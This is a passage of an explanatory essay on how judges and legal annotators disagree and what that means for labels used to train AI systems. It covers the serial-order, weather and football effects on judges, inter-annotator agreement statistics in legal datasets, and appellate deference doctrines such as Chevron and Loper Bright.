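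Asylum cases show the opposite trend. Plonsky, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects*, analysed 386,109 decisions by US immigration judges and found that judges became more lenient as they worked through a series of cases. The effect persisted across breaks and was stronger among experienced judges, neither of which fits the fatigue explanation. Plonsky and colleagues suggest that judges want to appear consistent, and so increasingly favour the side more likely to have a decision reviewed.

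A trainer therefore can't correct for case order by assuming that later decisions are too harsh. That adjustment might improve labels from the Arkansas arraignments, but it would make asylum labels worse if the later grants were already too generous.

### Outdoor temperature

In 2019, Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported that US immigration judges granted asylum less often on warmer days, even though they worked in climate-controlled buildings. In cases completed between January 2000 and September 2004, a 10°F increase lowered the grant rate by about 1.1 percentage points. A long dispute followed. *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* (Roodman, 2025) reviews it in the style of a judicial opinion.

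The legal scholar Holger Spamann found several errors in Heyes and Saberian's original analysis. They averaged the weather over the wrong hours because they used Greenwich time instead of local time. They matched the court in Arlington, Virginia, to readings from Arlington, Texas. They also counted withdrawn and abandoned applications, 27 percent of the total, as denials, although applicants, not judges, make those decisions.

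Heyes and Saberian also mistook the date the judge completed each case for the date of the hearing. Judges have some choice over the completion date. Spamann suggested to Roodman that a judge who dislikes refusing people in person might put off the denials and write them up on a day that was too hot to go outside. Denials would then be more common on hot days even if heat never affected a decision.

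The table shows how the estimate changed. The standard error measures uncertainty due to chance, and an estimate less than about two standard errors from zero could easily be a fluke.

| Cases and method | Change in grant rate per 10°F (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original analysis, 2000–04 | −1.08 | 0.27 |
| After corrections that both sides accept, 2000–04 | −0.37 | 0.38 |
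| The same, without Chinese applicants | −0.97 | 0.48 |
| Spamann's larger sample, 1990–2019 | +0.30 | 0.13 |

Heyes and Saberian accepted many of the corrections and agreed that the result did not extend to the longer period. But they argued that they should have excluded Chinese applicants, about a quarter of their sample, and without them the effect reappeared. They reasoned that many of these applicants were fleeing forced abortion or sterilisation, and that their claims came under special rules and involved facts that were easier to prove.

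Roodman reads this as a claim that judges had less discretion in the Chinese cases, and rejects it. Judges' grant rates varied as widely for Chinese applicants as for others, and Fischman's New York figures show the same wide variation. When Roodman applied Heyes and Saberian's revised method to the Chinese applicants alone, heat appeared to make judges considerably more generous. Judges without discretion could not have responded to heat in either direction.

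Roodman concludes that the original finding probably resulted from what he calls filtration. Researchers, referees and editors all prefer striking results, so a chance pattern is more likely to be published than a null result, even if nobody intends to mislead. Heyes and Saberian offered no theory of why heat would affect decisions about non-Chinese applicants in those five years but not decisions in the larger samples. Spamann's positive estimate illustrates the need for caution. It is more than two standard errors from zero, but he did not conclude that warm weather makes judges kinder.

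Results from other tribunals are mostly negative. Heyes and Saberian also found that the California parole board released fewer prisoners on warm days in 2012–15, but Roodman found no clear effect when he applied their revised method to 2016–19. Spamann found no effect in federal sentencing. Studies in Texas and India found harsher outcomes in hot weather, although Roodman notes that nobody has checked them as thoroughly.

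The largest test, Evans and Siminski's *The Effect of Outside Temperature on Criminal Court Sentencing Decisions* (2021), analysed 2.8 million criminal cases from New South Wales, Australia. An increase of 10°F raised the chance of a guilty outcome by 0.04 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the study could rule out an increase of more than about 0.15 points. Temperature had little room to matter in many of these cases. For example, 99 percent of defendants charged with drink-driving, the most common charge, were found guilty. But Evans and Siminski also found no effect across different types of crime, or on the severity of punishment. Their paper appeared in the journal *Series of Unsurprising Results in Economics*, and publishing unsurprising results could be one remedy for the filtering of findings before publication.

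### The previous ruling

A smaller effect comes from the order of individual asylum decisions. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) examined 150,357 decisions by 357 immigration judges and found that judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted the previous claim. Each judge generally hears randomly assigned cases in order of arrival, so a strong claim should be no less likely to follow a grant than a denial.

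The effect was larger for judges who did not grant or deny nearly every claim. For those judges, it reached 3.3 points when they heard both cases on the same day and both applicants had entered the asylum process in the same way. Within that group, judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant a claim after two grants in a row than after two denials.

Chen and colleagues calculate the share of decisions that the previous ruling changed as 2*ba*(1 − *a*), where *b* is the effect and *a* is the overall grant rate. In the full sample, with *b* = 0.005 and *a* = 0.29, the share is about 0.2 percent. In the narrow group it is 1.6 percent. The lower figure is the better guide to a whole dataset, since the higher one comes from the cases where the effect was strongest.

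Chen and colleagues think the most likely cause is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar results is due to end. A judge who has just granted a strong claim may expect the next one to be weak. Alternatively, the next claim may look weaker by comparison. They could not fully separate these explanations, but a quota for grants fits the results less well, because the order of recent rulings mattered as well as their number.

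Asylum records do not show which decisions were wrong, but baseball data show which umpires' calls were. An umpire should call a strike if the pitch passes through a defined zone, and cameras record where it went. Chen and colleagues found that umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called one on the previous pitch, even for pitches in the same place. The effect more than doubled near the edge of the zone. If asylum judges behave similarly, the previous ruling will matter most in close cases like the printer's, where trainers most need reliable labels.

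The main weakness of the asylum result is that nobody could check the merits of the claims. If strong and weak claims tended to alternate, unbiased judges would look biased. Chen and colleagues found no such alternation in the features they could observe. They also note that similar claims are more likely to arrive together, for example when a war breaks out, which would hide the effect rather than create it. Plonsky and colleagues found that leniency grew, but this doesn't contradict the asylum result, because a judge could become gradually more lenient over a long series and still tend to alternate from one case to the next.

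### Football results

*Mood and the malleability of moral reasoning* (Chen and Loecher, 2025) reports that immigration judges granted asylum 1.4 percentage points more often on the day after their city's professional football team won than on the day after it lost. Most of the effect was on applicants without a lawyer. Federal trial judges were also 0.6 percentage points less likely to impose a prison sentence after a win, but only if they lived in the state where they were born. A lawyer's or defendant's mood would not depend on the judge's birthplace, so this suggests that the game affected the judges themselves.

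The study draws on 1.5 million decisions over three decades, so its results are less likely to be due to chance than those of a small experiment. But Chen and Loecher also report that bad weather had the opposite effect to a win, which is hard to reconcile with Spamann's critique, an early version of which was titled *No, Judges Are Not Influenced by Outdoor Temperature (or Other Weather)*. Chatziathanasiou considers research on sport, sleep and weather less robust than research on judges' ideology, partly because much of it starts from an intuition rather than a theory. Roodman's worry about filtration also applies here, since researchers can test many irrelevant events and are more likely to publish results for those that seem to matter.

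### Compared with a change of judge

The football and previous-case effects, even if real, are small compared with the differences between judges. But it would be misleading to compare the 1.4 points for football with the gap of more than 80 points between New York's strictest and most generous judges, because the football figure is an average over all judges and the gap is between extremes.

The average gap between two randomly chosen judges is a fairer comparison. Changing the judge would alter at least 28.8 percent of outcomes in the Chinese asylum claims that Fischman studied in New York. Changing the football result would alter at least 1.4 percent of asylum decisions, and changing the previous ruling would alter at least 0.5 percent. All three figures are minimums because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Fischman's figure also covers only one nationality in one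 court, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

On the distribution reading, the choice of judges therefore matters far more than the day on which they decide. If 70 percent of a bench would grant the printer's claim, an average football effect would change her soft label by about 0.01, while adding a few strict judges to the bench could change it much more. The measured influences may still be only a small part of occasion noise, since court records do not show whether a judge slept badly or quarrelled at breakfast.

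### The hungry judge as an argument for AI

The parole study became famous far beyond psychology. By October 2021 it had more than 1,400 citations, according to Chatziathanasiou. Daniel Kahneman, who had edited the paper for the journal, described it in the bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Writers on AI and law often use it to answer the worry that algorithms may be biased. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for example, argued in 2017 that people with this worry overlook the biases of human judges, whose decisions, she said, depend on whether they are hungry.

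Chatziathanasiou accepts that human bias can be a good reason to consider automated aids, but thinks this study should not be used as evidence of that bias. If judges seem to keep people in prison because they are hungry, almost any alternative looks like an improvement, and its risks get too little attention. Exaggerating the faults of courts can also damage public trust in them. In 2018 Germany's far-right AfD party cited the study in a Facebook post that called for putting judges on a diet so that they would give harsher sentences.

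Chatziathanasiou concludes that, on the evidence discussed, there is no hungry-judge effect. Glöckner is more cautious, leaving part of the decline unexplained and allowing that fatigue may have contributed. Chatziathanasiou imagines Israeli legislators responding to the study by handing the boards' decisions to an algorithm, which could introduce new risks without fixing a real problem. This warning holds even if a small effect exists. If the developers trained the algorithm on the boards' past rulings, its training data would also include any mistakes that hunger had caused.

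## How often lawyers agree when they label legal documents

Courts supply only some of the labels in legal datasets. Dataset builders pay lawyers or law students to supply others, such as which paragraph of a contract sets the renewal date. Builders can have several annotators label the same item independently, but courts rarely have several judges decide the same case independently. Disagreement between annotators is therefore much easier to measure than disagreement between judges.

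### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It can mislead when one label is rare. Suppose two lawyers read the same 100 contract clauses and mark the ones that let a party cancel without notice:

| | Second lawyer: yes | Second lawyer: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First lawyer: yes** | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **First lawyer: no** | 5 | 89 | 94 |
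| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 90 clauses, but on only one of the eleven that either of them marked. Two people who each marked six clauses at random would do almost as well. They would both say yes 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36 percent of the time and both say no 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36 percent of the time, for an expected agreement of 88.72 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators improve on this:

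kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. If each lawyer had marked 50 of 100 clauses "yes" and they had agreed on 45 yeses and 45 noes, percentage agreement would still be 90 percent, but kappa would be 0.80.

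Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. For larger groups, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. By convention, labels are considered reliable if alpha is at least 0.80, and an alpha of at least 0.67 is enough for tentative conclusions. Neither statistic shows whether the labels are correct.

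### Contract clauses and EU regulations

Some contract labels require little judgment. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset for which law students highlighted passages on 41 subjects, such as the governing law and the renewal term, in 510 commercial contracts. The students trained for 70 to 100 hours and followed more than 100 pages of rules. Three other annotators then verified each label. Hendrycks and colleagues conservatively value this work at over $2 million.

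Verification makes labels more consistent, but it doesn't show how often two students would have highlighted the same passage independently. People who check a colleague's answer may accept one they would not have chosen themselves, according to research on medical coding quoted in *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?* (Barnett and Godjevac, 2011). Percentage agreement would also be nearly useless here, because the passages on any one subject make up about 0.25 percent of a contract on average. Two students who highlighted completely different passages of that length would still agree on about 99.5 percent of the text.

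Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy (2024), in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, measured agreement between annotators working independently. Eight third-year law students trained for three months and then labelled 200 provisions of EU regulations, with two or three students assigned to each type of label. They first worked alone, then learned where they had disagreed, but not what the others had chosen, and could revise their answers. Finally, one of the researchers corrected labels that seemed to break the guidelines.

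| What the students looked for | Working alone | After their own revisions | After the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to other laws | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Quantities | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Obligations | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Prohibitions | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Rights | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Powers | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The scores are Cohen's kappa for references and quantities, and Krippendorff's alpha for the rest. A "power" here is the authority to impose obligations, permissions or prohibitions on others. Working alone, the students had 89 percent raw agreement on powers but an alpha of only 0.25, because powers were rare.

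### Which documents are relevant to a lawsuit

In US lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. This process, called discovery, can involve millions of emails, and lawyers have traditionally labelled every one as relevant or not.

*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) tested how consistently lawyers label documents. When Verizon bought MCI, the US Justice Department asked for documents about the deal, and Verizon used 225 attorneys to review 1.6 million items. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each labelled a random sample of 5,000 of these documents without knowing the original labels.

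The original attorneys had marked 9.8 percent of the sample as relevant, while Team A marked 24.2 percent and Team B 28.8 percent. Team A agreed with the original review on 75.6 percent of documents, but most of these were irrelevant ones, and the kappa calculated from the counts is only 0.16. Team A marked fewer than half of the 488 documents that the original attorneys had marked as relevant, even though it marked more than twice as many overall. Kappa between the two new teams was 0.24.

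A senior Verizon litigator then settled the 1,487 disagreements between the two teams, siding with Team A 796 times and Team B 691 times. The settled labels agreed with the original review on 79.8 percent of documents, but kappa was still only 0.20. The gain in agreement over Team A's labels came entirely from documents that both reviews considered irrelevant.

Barnett and Godjevac, who worked for the software company Autonomy, report a similar exercise with seven teams of attorneys. A client had asked five review companies and two law firms to label the same 28,000 documents so that it could choose the best company. All seven teams agreed on only 43 percent of the document groups (usually an email and its attachments). Pairs of teams agreed on 75 percent on average, with kappas from 0.34 to 0.70. The client could not choose a company because it trusted neither law firm's labels enough to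 use them as the standard.

Much of this disagreement came from different thresholds. The strictest team marked 23 percent of the groups as relevant and the most inclusive marked 54 percent, so by Fischman's lower limit they had to disagree on at least 31 percent. They disagreed on 34 percent, and only about 2 percent of the groups were relevant to the strict team but not to the inclusive one. A clearer instruction about borderline documents might have removed most of this disagreement. It would have helped much less with the Verizon documents, where the reviewers often chose different documents as well as different numbers of them.

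### Mistakes or differences of opinion

Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, challenge some specialists' conclusion that disagreement this common shows relevance is a matter of opinion. They asked eleven volunteers, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, which of 25 drawings of the letter T were taller than they were wide. The volunteers gave nine different sets of answers, and some pairs agreed on fewer than a fifth of the letters, even though a ruler could settle every case. The volunteers' accuracy ranged from 48 to 96 percent.

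To find a standard for checking labels on legal documents, Grossman and Cormack used the 2009 Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research competition sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Law students and contract attorneys labelled about 49,000 documents for seven mock lawsuits. The competing teams could appeal any label to a senior lawyer who had written guidelines for that lawsuit. The teams appealed about 3,000 labels, and the senior lawyers overturned 89 percent of them.

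Grossman and Cormack judged whether reasonable people could disagree about a sample of the overturned labels. They thought the senior lawyer was clearly right in nearly 90 percent of cases and clearly wrong in about 5 percent, and that only about 5 percent were arguable. They had expected most of the documents to be borderline. For example, one request asked for documents about destroying evidence. An email that used "rip it to shreds" as a figure of speech was clearly irrelevant, but one about deleting spare copies of a credit list was arguable.

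These results support the error reading for this task, with some reservations. The teams chose which labels to appeal and may have concentrated on obvious mistakes. Grossman and Cormack had both taken part in the competition, and Grossman was the senior lawyer for one of the seven lawsuits. When she judged ten of her own most doubtful documents again, without seeing her earlier answers, she confirmed five, reversed three and called two arguable. The guidelines also made the question much narrower than an open-ended legal standard. A reviewer can check whether an email mentions shredding by rereading it, but can't learn from the printer's file how much danger makes her fear well founded.

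### Which facts matter in a human-rights case

*From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023) studied a task that requires more legal judgment. Two experts in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the European Convention that the applicant relied on, they predicted whether the court would find a violation and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. This produced 76 case-article pairs.

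The two experts' word-by-word kappa averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. Only 13 of the 76 pairs scored above 0.4. On average, one expert highlighted 485 words per pair and the other 373, out of case descriptions that averaged 2,764 words.

To explain the disagreement, Xu and colleagues divide its possible causes into those in the material and those in the annotators:

| Source | Cause | Example |
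|---|---|---|
| Material | Genuine ambiguity | The Convention's abstract wording supports more than one interpretation |
| Material | How someone wrote the text | The court's staff summarised the facts in a repetitive or unclear way |
| Material | Missing context | The annotators don't know which part of an article the applicant relied on |
| Annotator | Noise | Careless highlighting or awkward software |
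| Annotator | Subjectivity | The annotators have different opinions or legal training |
| Annotator | Change over time | An annotator's views change, or the case law does |

When annotators disagree because one of them highlighted carelessly, the disagreement fits the view that one label is wrong. Disagreement over ambiguous text fits the view that the law doesn't settle on a single correct label. Disagreement caused by missing context fits neither view, because two annotators who fill the gap differently are answering different questions.

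Missing context was the best-supported cause of disagreement. Agreement was lower for Article 6, the right to a fair trial, which has many parts (a kappa of 0.15, compared with 0.26 for other articles). It was lowest, at 0.09, for allegations missing from the court's database. These were often secondary complaints. Xu and colleagues had added them to the list, but the experts said they also needed to know which complaints were the main ones. Agreement was also lower when the facts filled more paragraphs.

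The evidence for genuine ambiguity was weaker. The experts did not agree any less on cases the court had selected as especially important, which often raise new legal questions. They agreed more on cases that had divided the judges (kappa 0.34) than on unanimous ones (0.22). Xu and colleagues suggest that the law in those cases may have since become settled. Another possible explanation is that people can agree on which facts matter and still disagree about the result, as Judges A and B did when they weighed the same facts about the printer differently.

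The experts' predictions could have tested this explanation, but the paper gives two incompatible descriptions of how they were coded. It interprets the result to mean that the experts agreed more about the facts when they predicted different outcomes, but its definition of the variable implies that they agreed more when they predicted the same outcome.

### Whether agreement falls as judgment increases

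The EU study gives the best evidence that agreement depends on the type of label, because students labelled the same provisions under similar conditions. Measured by alpha, agreement was highest for references and quantities, which students could usually recognise from the wording, and lowest for rights and powers, which depend on legal concepts. But different students labelled references and powers, and rare labels can lower alpha even when the task is no harder. Students agreed more often on powers (89 percent) than on the consequences in "if–then" rules (80 percent), although alpha was higher for the consequences.

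Across studies, the pattern is much less clear:

| Task | Percentage agreement | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|
| References in EU law (van Dijck and colleagues) | not reported | 0.91 |
| Powers in EU law (van Dijck and colleagues) | 89% | 0.25 |
| Relevance, Verizon documents (Roitblat and colleagues) | 70–76% | 0.15–0.24 |
| Relevance, seven teams (Barnett and Godjevac) | 66–85% | 0.34–0.70 |
| Important facts in human-rights cases (Xu and colleagues) | not reported | 0.24 on average |

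Agreement differs as much between the two relevance studies as it does between many of the tasks, partly because the studies chose documents differently. In 2008, TREC had new assessors label a sample in which earlier assessors had considered half the documents relevant. The new and earlier assessors agreed on 71.3 percent of the documents, about the same as Team B and the original Verizon review. But with an even split, the agreement expected by chance is 50 percent, so kappa is about 0.43, compared with 0.15 for Team B and the original review.

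The studies also measured agreement differently. The human-rights study compared individual words, while the EU study counted two highlighted passages as agreeing if one contained the other. The seven teams had about three hours of training in the subject of their case, and the EU students had three months. The similar scores for the Verizon documents and the human-rights cases therefore don't show that the two tasks are equally difficult.

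### What guidelines removed and what survived

Some disagreements disappeared when annotators looked again. In the EU study, alpha for prohibitions rose from 0.49 to 0.71 after the students rechecked their labels knowing only where they had disagreed. They had probably overlooked some prohibitions the first time. A single line in the guidelines could settle other disagreements. For example, one student counted technical standards from the International Organization for Standardization as "law" and another did not.

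Disagreement about rights and powers lasted longer. For example, some students labelled a provision that member states "shall establish a legal and administrative framework" as an obligation, and others labelled it as a power. Both labels are defensible because the states must act, but will use their authority over others to do so. Students also disagreed about whether inspectors "empowered" to contact patients in a clinical trial had a right or only a permission.

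The arbiter's corrections brought most scores close to 1, but van Dijck and colleagues doubt that all the disagreements the arbiter resolved were errors. They suspect that the arbiter often replaced one reasonable interpretation of the guidelines with another. A high score after this kind of correction mainly shows that the labels follow one person's view.

One student also disagreed with their own earlier labels. When they labelled "if–then" rules in 20 provisions a second time, the two sets of answers matched no better than chance (a kappa of −0.08). Yet the student's original labels for all 200 provisions had agreed well with those of two colleagues, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.79. Van Dijck et al. infer that the student saw more than one answer as justified. But 20 provisions is a small sample, and the student may have been less careful the second time.

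### Annotators compared with judges

A dataset builder can rewrite the annotation guidelines whenever annotators disagree, and the new version defines the correct label. A judge can't ask Congress what "well-founded fear" means before ruling on the printer's claim. Guidelines can therefore settle an open question, but only for that dataset. If a manual told annotators to treat a fear as well founded whenever the risk exceeds 10 percent, they might agree more often, but courts would not have to accept that threshold.

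Unlike judges, annotators also have no authority over anyone and hear no opposing parties. A lawyer in court will point out a document that the judge has missed, but annotators usually read alone. In their study of split votes, Xu and colleagues note that judges' decisions can also change the law that later judges apply. They expect carelessness to play an insignificant part in those votes.

The TREC competition resembled a court more than most annotation projects do, because teams with something at stake could appeal to a senior lawyer. But its error rate is a poor estimate of how often judges err. The first reviewers each worked through many documents without hearing arguments about any of them, so they probably overlooked more than a judge would after a hearing.

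### How datasets record disagreement

In *I beg to differ*, Braun (2023) surveyed how legal machine-learning datasets handle conflicting annotations and found that every dataset analyzed had all traces of disagreement removed. The dataset builders often published little about how they turned the initial labels into the final ones.

Van Dijck and colleagues report that Braun examined 29 publications and found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76 and an average Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.68. These averages can include only projects that published a score. They may also mix scores from before and after discussion, which differed greatly in the EU study.

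Van Dijck and colleagues list several earlier datasets that a single legal expert labelled, which keeps any disagreement between lawyers out of the data. A model trained on such a dataset may reproduce that expert's labels very well, but its score doesn't measure whether another lawyer would agree with them.

### Computers measured against lawyers

Agreement between lawyers also provides a baseline for judging how well computers label documents. Roitblat and colleagues had two commercial systems label the Verizon documents. Both agreed with the original attorneys on about 83 percent of documents, more than either human team did. The counts give kappas of 0.25 and 0.29 for the systems, compared with 0.16 and 0.15 for the human teams. But the original labels were unreliable, so the result shows only that the systems matched them better than the human teams did.

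In the human-rights study, Xu and colleagues compared the experts' highlighting with the words that most influenced several models' predictions of the outcome. The average kappa was between 0.09 and 0.12, about half the experts' agreement with each other. Giving the models the text of the relevant article improved their predictions but hardly changed the kappa. A model can therefore predict an outcome correctly without relying on the facts that lawyers consider important.

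Developers now also ask people to compare language models' answers, then train new models on those people's preferences. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two such datasets in which people disagreed about more than 30 percent of the examples. In that analysis, fewer than a quarter of the disagreements came from pure annotation error, and most of the rest came from differences such as how much people valued brevity or detail.

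These were general datasets, so the figures are not a baseline for lawyers who grade legal answers. Those lawyers could disagree about style as well as law. If one prefers an answer because it is shorter and another prefers the other because it cites the right precedent, a label that records only which answer each chose would not distinguish a difference in taste from a possible legal error.

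## Deference doctrines: where the law accepts a range of answers

In the TREC competition, senior lawyers could replace any label that a team had challenged if they thought it was wrong. Appeals judges often have less freedom. They may have to uphold a decision they would not have made themselves, because the law lets them ask only whether it was acceptable. The *standard of review* determines how wrong a decision must be before a higher court will overturn it, and appeals judges normally state it in their opinions. A dataset builder can therefore often tell whether the judges looked for the right answer or only checked that the earlier decision was acceptable.

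### Four American standards

US federal appeals courts mostly use four standards:

| Standard | What it usually covers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| De novo | Questions of law, such as what a statute means | The higher court decides the question afresh |
| Clear error | A trial judge's findings of fact | The finding stands unless the higher court has a "definite and firm conviction" that it is a mistake |
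| Substantial evidence | A government agency's findings of fact | The finding stands if a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate to support it |
| Abuse of discretion | Choices that the law leaves to the trial judge, such as a sentence | The choice stands unless it is unreasonable or rests on a legal mistake |

*Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) shows how the clear-error test works. A trial judge found that a town had refused to hire a woman as its recreation director because of her sex. An appeals court read the evidence differently and reversed. The Supreme Court restored the finding because the trial judge's reading was plausible. It held that a judge who chooses between two permissible views of the evidence has not clearly erred.

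Despite its name, substantial evidence only has to be more than a "mere scintilla". A finding survives this test slightly more easily than it survives review for clear error.

In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court applied the abuse-of-discretion standard to a criminal sentence. Brian Gall had sold ecstasy as a student but gave it up and rebuilt his life before prosecutors charged him. The advisory guidelines recommended at least 30 months in prison, but the judge gave him probation. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence and said that an appeals court can't reverse just because it could reasonably have chosen a different one. But a judge has no discretion to misread the law, so applying the wrong legal test is always an abuse of discretion.

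### State convictions in federal court

Federal judges use a still more deferential test when a state prisoner files a habeas petition, the kind of request that the immigration detainees made. A 1996 statute lets them grant the petition only if the state court applied the Constitution unreasonably, not just incorrectly. Under the Supreme Court's *Harrington v. Richter* (2011), the federal judge works out which arguments supported or could have supported the state ruling, then asks whether fair-minded jurists could disagree about whether those arguments conflict with Supreme Court precedent. If they could, the ruling stands.

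After a California jury convicted Joshua Richter of murder, he argued that his lawyer should have consulted a blood expert. California's highest court rejected the claim without giving reasons, so the federal judges on habeas review had to consider arguments the state judges may not have had in mind. The Supreme Court held that even a strong case for the prisoner doesn't make the state court's contrary conclusion unreasonable. It added that the more general a rule is, the more leeway courts have in applying it. Decisions under open-ended standards are therefore especially likely to survive habeas review, so a trainer learns less from their survival.

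The Supreme Court's *Klein v. Martin* (2026) acknowledges that federal judges must sometimes deny relief in cases they would have analysed differently. Prosecutors had not disclosed a forensic report that could have discredited a witness. The state court thought the jury would have convicted Charles Martin anyway. A federal appeals court held that no fair-minded jurist could agree, but the Supreme Court reversed. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS January orders reverse decision granting new homicide trial* (2026) notes that a prisoner must show "far more" than clear error.

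Judges can disagree about the range of acceptable answers as well as about which answer is right. Biale's *Beyond a Reasonable Disagreement* describes continuing confusion in habeas law about what "reasonable" means. In Martin's case, the two federal courts reviewed the same state ruling and disagreed about whether reasonable people might accept it. A dataset built in 2025 would have followed the federal appeals court and labeled the state ruling a glaring error, and that label would have been out of date by the end of January 2026.

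### England and Strasbourg

English courts use a similar test for decisions by public authorities. In 1947 the town of Wednesbury let a cinema open on Sundays on condition that it admitted no children under fifteen, and the owners challenged the condition. The Court of Appeal held that it could intervene only if the decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. Lord Greene's example of such a decision was dismissing a teacher for having red hair. The court upheld the condition, but it would also have upheld a neighbouring town's decision to let children in. Lawyers still call this test *Wednesbury* unreasonableness, although courts now look more closely at decisions that affect fundamental rights.

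The European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities a "margin of appreciation", meaning some room to decide how to protect a right. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), an English court had convicted a publisher over *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren with a section on sex. The book circulated freely in most of the other countries bound by the European Convention. The Court still found no violation of freedom of expression, reasoning that Europe had no uniform conception of morals and that national authorities were better placed to judge local needs. The margin tends to be narrower when most European countries agree on an issue.

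The label "no violation" is correct for Britain, but the countries that allowed the book had also complied with the Convention, so the label doesn't show whether a country should ban it. A model trained to predict the Court's rulings can learn the label as it stands, but a model meant to advise a government could learn from it that human rights law favours a ban, when the law permits either choice.

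Deferential decisions in other courts have the same ambiguity. The question of whether a trial judge abused her discretion has one answer, even if the question she decided had two acceptable answers. Whoever builds the dataset has to choose which question to label.

### From permissible readings to a single best one

For forty years, US courts also accepted a range of answers to some questions of law. *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) concerned a limit on pollution from any "stationary source". The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat all the equipment in an industrial plant as one source, so that a fall in emissions from one device could offset a rise from another. Under the Supreme Court's two-step test, judges had to follow the statute if it clearly answered the question. If it was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any permissible reading by the agency,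 even if they would have chosen another. The agency could later switch to a different permissible reading, and courts had to accept that one too.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law on how courts review agencies, requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves. Under *Chevron*, courts had presumed that Congress wants agencies to resolve ambiguities in statutes, but Roberts wrote that many ambiguities are accidental. He held that every statute has a "single, best meaning" and that if another reading "is not the best, it is not permissible". The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) calls this the decision's most important premise.

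The premise that a statute has one best reading resembles Dworkin's view that nearly every case has a right answer, but the Court offers little support for it. Roberts pointed out that judges always settle on one reading when no agency is involved. But their job requires them to choose one, and they could do so even if two readings were equally good. Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought that Congress's instructions sometimes leave a question unanswered. The courts that disagreed over bond hearings each had to announce a best reading, whether or not one existed.

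*Loper Bright* left the results of earlier *Chevron* cases in place. If a court upheld an agency's reading as permissible in 1995, that ruling can still be binding, even though the judges may never have asked whether the reading was the best one. A trainer who wants a model to know the law in force should keep the ruling as a label, but it is poor evidence of how to interpret a statute.

The decision also lets courts accept a range of answers in some cases. Judges still defer to agencies on facts and policy, and the best reading of a statute may be that it gives the agency a choice. Roberts gave "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of terms that leave agencies flexibility, and many open-ended standards use similar words.

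The Supreme Court relied on this kind of flexibility a year later. A federal board had prepared an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages and approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the report did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. Justice Kavanaugh (2025), writing for five justices in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, reversed that ruling. The statute calls for a "detailed" report. Kavanaugh treated the meaning of "detailed" as a question of law for judges, but left it to the agency to decide whether a given report is detailed enough. He wrote that courts should accept such choices if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

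Kavanaugh also held that the law did not require the board to study separate drilling and refining projects. Three other justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board could not lawfully have rejected the railway because of those projects' effects. A dataset that recorded only "approval upheld" would combine a ruling about what the agency was free to choose with rulings about what the statute meant.

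*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a critical comment on the case of the same name in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the Court could equally well have decided for itself what makes a report detailed, and that it spent only a few sentences explaining why it did not. Whether a question was classed as law or discretion used to matter less, because agencies received deference on both. The comment cites a 2008 study by Miles and Sunstein, who found that courts upheld agencies about 64 percent of the time under either kind of review. Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide questions of law afresh but mostly defer to agencies on questions of discretion. A trainer who codes questions of law as having one answer and questions of discretion as having several is relying on a distinction that judges have not clearly explained.

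### What counts as persecution

The Supreme Court's *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026) deals with the asylum standard itself. Douglas Urias-Orellana fled El Salvador with his wife and child in 2021. A hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family. The family had moved several times, but men kept threatening Urias-Orellana and demanding money, and one assaulted him when he visited his home town.

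The immigration judge believed this account but held that it did not amount to persecution or a well-founded fear of it. Under the regional appeals court's precedents, death threats count as past persecution only if they are menacing enough to cause "significant actual suffering or harm". Urias-Orellana had submitted no medical or psychological evidence of such harm. The judge also noted that Urias-Orellana had escaped danger after many of his moves. The Board of Immigration Appeals agreed.

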